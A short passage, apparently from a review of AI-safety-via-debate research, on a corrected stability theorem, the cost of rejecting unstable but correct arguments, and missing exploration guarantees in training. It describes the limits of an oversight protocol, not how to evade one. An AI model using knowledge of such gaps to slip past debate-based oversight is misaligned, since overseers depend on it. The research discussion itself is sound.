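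An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. When the only arguments Alice has are unstable, the method rejects them even if they are correct. This is safe but makes debate less useful, particularly for long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that provers could submit machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts and use debate for the rest.

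Exploration guarantees are still needed despite the theorem. Its proof shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that nobody can run, because every step uses the correct answers. Ordinary training has to find that estimator some other way, and in Guan and Hou's experiments it did not. Buhl and colleagues built their safety argument around this form of debate and still list exploration guarantees as a major gap.
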